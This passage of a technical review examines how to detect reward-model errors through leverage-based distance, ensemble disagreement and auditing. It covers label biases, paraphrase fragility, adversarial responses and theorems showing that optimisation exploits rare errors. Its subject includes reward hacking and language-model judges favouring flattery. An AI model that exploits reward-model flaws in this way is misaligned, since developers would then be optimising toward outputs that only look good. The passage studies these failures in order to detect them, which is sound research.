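Taken at face value, the table shows that disagreement ranks the three policies in the correct order and distance in the reverse order. The paper reports perfect rank correlations and treats the correlation between the constraint and reward hacking as statistically significant.

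However, three conditions are too few for a rank correlation to be significant. Three values can be ordered in six ways, and two of these give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. If the constraint had no effect, the chance of a result this extreme would be two in six, so the exact two-sided p-value is 1/3, above the 0.05 threshold.

The distance measure is also crude. It uses a single centre for UltraFeedback, which covers many kinds of general request, while the answers are all about school mathematics. Cosine distances of 0.175 and 0.163 correspond to angles of about 34 and 33 degrees, and a one-degree difference could easily come from answer length or layout. A nearest-neighbour distance or a leverage score might have ranked the policies differently.

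The paper's distance figures come from responses generated after DPO but before reinforcement learning, while its disagreement figures come from different responses, generated during reinforcement learning. The policies could have moved away from the training data between the two measurements.

The measure of reward hacking also has a problem. At each evaluation, the paper divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. It counts only positive gaps as hacking. In the run with the weak constraint, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A gap like this would result if the policy solved no problems in its first evaluation and about 36% in a later one, because the formula would then divide 0.36 by a tiny constant included only to avoid dividing by zero.

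If so, any correct answers in a later evaluation would have pushed the gap far below zero and removed that evaluation from the total. The weakly constrained policy would then have a low reward hacking score mostly because it started badly. The ranking of the three policies could still be right, but these numbers are poor evidence for it.

The paper's own explanation is also inconsistent. It concludes that cautious training pushes responses out of the reward models' training distribution, but its measurements show the responses moving slightly closer to that distribution. The paper also suggests, more modestly, that reward models can disagree about responses near their training data. This suggestion doesn't depend on the order of the three policies, and it is a good reason not to treat disagreement as a substitute for distance.

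### What each signal costs

Zhang and colleagues' main practical argument for leverage is that it needs little compute and memory. The developer builds the matrix M in one pass through the preference data, inverts it once, and keeps the inverse. For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, the inverse takes up about 67 megabytes, compared with about 28 gigabytes for two extra 7-billion-parameter reward models at the usual precision.

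The difference in computation is larger still. Running two extra 7B models on a 500-token response takes about 7 trillion multiplications, compared with 17 million for the leverage score. Each additional reward model also has to be trained, which took Zhang and colleagues roughly a day on eight A100 processors.

Some ensembles add little compute, though. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses ten linear heads on a shared language model, so one run of the model produces all ten scores. Calculating the scores from the 2,048-dimensional embedding takes 20,480 multiplications, one for each weight in the heads, compared with about 4 million for a leverage score in the same embedding. Both are negligible next to running the language model, so compute is no reason to prefer leverage to an ensemble of heads.

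However, the ensembles that need the least compute may be less useful. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports earlier experiments in which ensembles of adapters improved best-of-N about as much as full ensembles, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little. Adapters save memory, but the language model still has to run once for each adapter. The paper also notes a criticism that ordinary adapters end up too alike, which has led some researchers to add a training penalty to keep them different.

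Measuring disagreement requires only scores, so an outsider can do it with several public reward models. The outsider first has to put the models' scores on a common scale and remove any constant that a model adds to all its scores for a given prompt.

### Do they miss the same errors?

For linear heads on a shared embedding, distance and disagreement are nearly the same thing. If the heads' weights have covariance matrix C, the variance of their scores for a response with embedding z is exactly

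z'Cz.

This is a squared leverage score with C in place of M⁻¹. If the heads were random draws from the Bayesian head's distribution, C would estimate H⁻¹, and disagreement would be a noisy version of the Bayesian head's uncertainty. With ten heads, the standard error of the estimated variance would be 47% of the true variance. Calculating the distance directly would then be better, because it would give the same information without the noise.

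Real heads are not draws from that distribution. Their differences depend on random starting weights, the order of the data and how long training lasts. But like leverage, their disagreement can't reveal an error in ranking two responses with the same embedding, because every head gives both responses the same score.

An ensemble with all its layers trained can avoid this blind spot, because each member has its own embedding. Suppose one member represents a correct proof and a copy with a wrong sign almost identically, while another represents them differently. The two members can then disagree about which proof is better, even though the difference between the proofs has leverage close to zero in the first member's embedding.

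Leverage can in turn reveal a risk that disagreement misses. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, but their proof doesn't apply to leverage, which also uses the embedding and the training data. For example, when every member of the ensemble has learned to rely on length instead of accuracy, leverage can be high even though the members agree. High leverage means that the training comparisons barely tested the ranking, which may still be correct.

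There is therefore a good theoretical case for combining distance with disagreement among fully trained reward models. How much this would help depends on how closely the two signals follow each other. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.3 with the size of the error, and their correlation with each other is c. The best weighted sum then has a correlation with error of

0.3 × √(2 / (1 + c)).

If the signals are unrelated, this is 0.42, a worthwhile improvement. If c is 0.8, this falls to 0.32, and the second signal adds almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues, *RewardUQ* and *Pessimism's Paradox* all measure both signals, but none reports c for individual responses, checks whether the signals miss the same errors, or tests the two combined.

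## Which errors occur close to the training data?

A reward model can misjudge outputs that closely resemble its training data when the training labels favour the wrong feature, a harmless edit changes the score, the correct score depends on something outside the text, or people disagree about the answer. Rare errors that optimisation exploits are a partial exception, because distance could catch some of them. The main studies of these errors did not measure distance in the reward model's embedding, so the evidence that the errors occur close to the training data is mostly indirect.

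### Biases in the labels

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several biases to the training labels. They studied four reward models trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs and examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one response in a pair contained a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

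A reward model can turn a slight imbalance like this into a constant preference. Suppose two responses are equally good and differ only in jargon. A model that fits the 54.4% exactly scores the one with jargon higher by log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. Nothing offsets this small difference, so the model ranks the response with jargon higher every time.

To test for such preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list format, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and for vagueness. They disagreed on about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. A preference for lists is therefore often right, and causes errors mainly when the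 better-formatted response has worse content, as in RM-Bench's hard pairs.

More recent reward models still have biases, some of them unexpected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and with a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding affected whether the correct answer won for all five models, although it should make no difference. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

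Other small additions changed the rankings. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces distance without correcting a bias in the labels. Suppose one direction in the embedding represents length. Its true weight is 0, but biased labels lead the model to learn a weight of 0.5. If n training pairs each differ by one unit in this direction, a new pair that does too has a leverage score of 1/√n, ignoring λ. The other factor in the leverage bound, √(Δ'MΔ), is 0.5√n, so the product is always 0.5. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 cuts the leverage score from 0.1 to 0.01, but the error stays at 0.5.

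Length bias seems to lie roughly along one direction in the embeddings. Fein and colleagues calculated the direction from the average embedding of short correct answers to that of long ones, then removed that component from every embedding. This reduced the length bias without retraining the model. A similar correction worked for expressions of uncertainty, but not for agreement with the user, which they could not separate from useful information. Correcting for length raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, in best-of-64 on school mathematics.

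Disagreement within an ensemble won't reveal a bias that every member has learned. Adding a different kind of judge helps only if its biases are different. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, which chose the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were closer to people on flattery, so the language-model judges would have introduced errors.

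Random auditing can catch a common bias if reviewers check the content carefully. If they like lists as much as the original annotators did, they will approve the same mistakes. Changing one feature at a time is a more direct test, but the developer has to suspect that feature first.

Fixing a known bias can also make another one worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterexamples, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this risk is general, because reward models rely on several correlated features and suppressing one can redirect optimisation towards the others.

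### Rewrites that keep the meaning

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten of the leading reward models of December 2024. The table shows some results for one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Put quotation marks around the text | 91% | 92% |
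| Delete one word | 91% | 89% |
| Add typing errors to 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes | 90% | 59% |
| Label correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" | 93% | 22% |

The amount of text changed is a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Typing errors lowered one model's performance by 4 points, while replacing letters with lookalikes lowered it by about 32. Other models had different weaknesses. For example, paraphrasing lowered the performance of a 20-billion-parameter InternLM model by only 8 points.

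The mathematics result is the clearest case of an error on familiar text. In RewardBench, every correct answer puts its final number in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, so the fall in accuracy from 95% to 73% means the model had partly relied on the format. Neither format is unusual, so a distance score would be unlikely to flag the swapped answers.

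For three of the changes, Wu and colleagues kept only rewrites with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original in a separate sentence encoder. This helps ensure that the meaning is similar, but they did not measure distance in the reward models' embeddings, which could still have changed a lot.

If two versions of a text get different scores, their embeddings must differ, because the score depends only on the embedding. But both embeddings can still be close to the training data. Look-alike letters, however, produce unusual sequences of tokens, so distance might well detect them.

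Comparing a reward model's scores for several paraphrases could catch some of the errors that distance misses. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five rewordings of each instruction made them more stable, but some rankings still depended on the wording. Training the model to give consistent scores improved stability and accuracy, and needed no extra queries when the model was in use.

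Wu and colleagues did something similar for text by adding a penalty to the training loss:

α (r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ))²,

where ỹ is a paraphrase of y. On RewardBench's chat-hard pairs, the average accuracy lost to rewriting fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, which is a real but smaller gain.

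*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for errors by identifying the words that most affect a ranking and having GPT-4o reword them until the ranking flips. Random auditing would find these errors only as often as they occur in ordinary outputs. Three of the ten models tested were language models that compare two responses directly, and they were about as fragile as the rest, so a second judge may have the same problem.

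### Rare errors that optimisation exploits

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all of its training distribution and still lead to a very bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, using two quantities. The expected error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. The regret is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst.

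The result applies when some policy has regret of at least L and the outputs it can produce have a total probability below ε in the training distribution. Some reward model then has an expected error of at most ε, yet optimising for it gives a policy with regret of at least L.

Here is an example with one prompt and three kinds of response.

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
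|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer in an ordinary style | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad answer in a rare style | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The expected error is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If pairs consist of random responses, the rare style appears in only about 0.2% of them, so it hardly affects ranking accuracy. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will always give the bad answer in the rare style, and its regret is 1.

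Fluri and colleagues also prove that a small enough expected error guarantees low regret, but the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest output. In this example, guaranteeing regret below 0.5 would take an expected error below about 0.00035. Language models can write an enormous number of responses, most of them extremely improbable, so no realistic amount of training would make the error small enough.

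They show in a separate theorem that a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose the starting policy has the same probabilities as the training data. If β is 0.1, the optimised policy gives the rare bad answer 97% of the time. Doubling β lowers this to 20%, but it would return to 97% if the false reward were 3 instead of 2. The expected error on the training data would still be only 0.003.

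This worst-case result proves that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that they don't know how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

Distance also has the best chance of detecting these errors, since they occur where the training data are sparse. It would detect a rare bad answer if the answer's embedding lay in a region with no training data, but not if the model gave it nearly the same embedding as good answers.

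Random auditing is much more likely to find the error after optimisation than before it. A random sample of 500 responses from the training distribution has only a 39% chance of including the rare style. Once the policy has learned to exploit the error, a reviewer would see the style in almost every response. Ensemble disagreement could give an earlier warning if other reward models had not made the same mistake.

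### Searching for errors with a second reward model

A developer can search for these errors instead of waiting for a policy to find them by accident. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They then added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model, and repeated the process.

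The search worked against three large reward models that were then among the best on RewardBench. Human judges agreed that the target model had wrongly preferred the adversarial response in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and in 83% and 79% for two Nemotron models. The errors differed between models, and the adversarial responses found for one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Disagreement between models is most useful for detecting errors like these, which are specific to one model.

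Disagreement between two reward models was much less useful on ordinary outputs than on adversarial ones. In a proxy-gold experiment, its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. The second figure probably overstates what disagreement alone can do. The method measures disagreement as the target model's score minus a multiple of the second model's score, so a low score from the second model directly increases it. That low score is itself evidence of a bad response, because both models learned from gold labels.

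Adversarial training delayed reward hacking. Policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models, although their best gold reward in the proxy-gold experiment was only slightly higher. The method took about three times as much computation as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

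Bukharin and colleagues describe the adversarial responses as out-of-distribution, but they define this by disagreement between reward models rather than distance from the training data, so it is unclear how many of the errors a distance score would have caught. They also note that the search misses responses that all the reward models overvalue, which would include those that benefit from a shared bias.

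The results are also a reason to be cautious about relying on a second judge. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, people confirmed 83% of the errors, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model only 24%.

### When the correct score depends on the policy

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution instead of the finished answer. Its score usually estimates the probability that a policy will reach the right answer from that point. To produce the training labels, developers have a policy finish each partial solution many times and count how often it succeeds. The correct score therefore depends on which policy finishes the solution.

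Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly. Let r be the predicted score, q₁ the success rate of the policy that produced the labels, and q₂ the success rate of the policy now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Distance from the training data might help to detect the first term, which is an ordinary prediction error, but it can't detect the second. Suppose a strong policy finishes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one does so 50% of the time. A score of 0.8 is right for the strong policy and 0.3 too high for the weak one, even though the text and its embedding are the same for both.

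Qiao and colleagues found both kinds of error in a process reward model for visual mathematics problems. When the policy stayed the same, the model's errors were centred on zero for familiar problem types and were considerably larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter policy finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems. The overestimate was larger on unfamiliar problems, but that test also used partial solutions written by the weaker policy, so the problem type may not be the only reason.

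Disagreement among reward models trained on the same labels can't measure this overestimate, because all the models learn the strong policy's success rate. Qiao and colleagues instead use an ensemble to reduce the scores, by giving more weight to the members with the lowest predictions. This and a second adjustment for each member's reliability lowered the average squared error from 0.209 to 0.173 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member, so if every member predicts between 0.78 and 0.82, no choice of weights will bring the score down to 0.5.

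Random auditing works well here and doesn't need human reviewers. The developer can pick partial solutions at random, have the current policy finish each one 16 times, and check the answers. The success rate for a single partial solution has a standard error of up to 0.125, but averaging over 100 of them reduces this sampling noise to about 0.01, which is small enough to detect a typical overestimate of 0.3.

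Preference reward models can have the same problem when the judges change, as seems to have happened to the Arena-trained model on safety pairs.

### Comparisons without a reliable answer

Some comparisons close to the training data have no reliable label, because the labeler was careless or because people want different things. If 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, a reward model that predicts exactly 60% is as good as it can be, but its ranking will still contradict a randomly chosen person's label 40% of the time.

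Adding a few labels helps only a little. The majority of three random judges would prefer the first response 65% of the time, so the perfect model would still count as wrong the other 35%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used majorities of three and acknowledge that their human labels may be noisy, so part of the 39.4% disagreement they measured could come from the labels rather than the reward models.

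Neither distance nor ensemble disagreement should be high for such a pair if the training data contain many like it. A learned variance or a small reward margin is more likely to identify it. A second judge adds another opinion, but if that judge is confident, it can hide the fact that people disagree about the answer.

An audit can distinguish pairs on which people disagree from real errors only if several people label each pair independently. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, at least nine of ten judges would agree only about 5% of the time. Ten labels per pair are expensive, but an auditor who collects only one will count some of the reward model's best predictions as mistakes.
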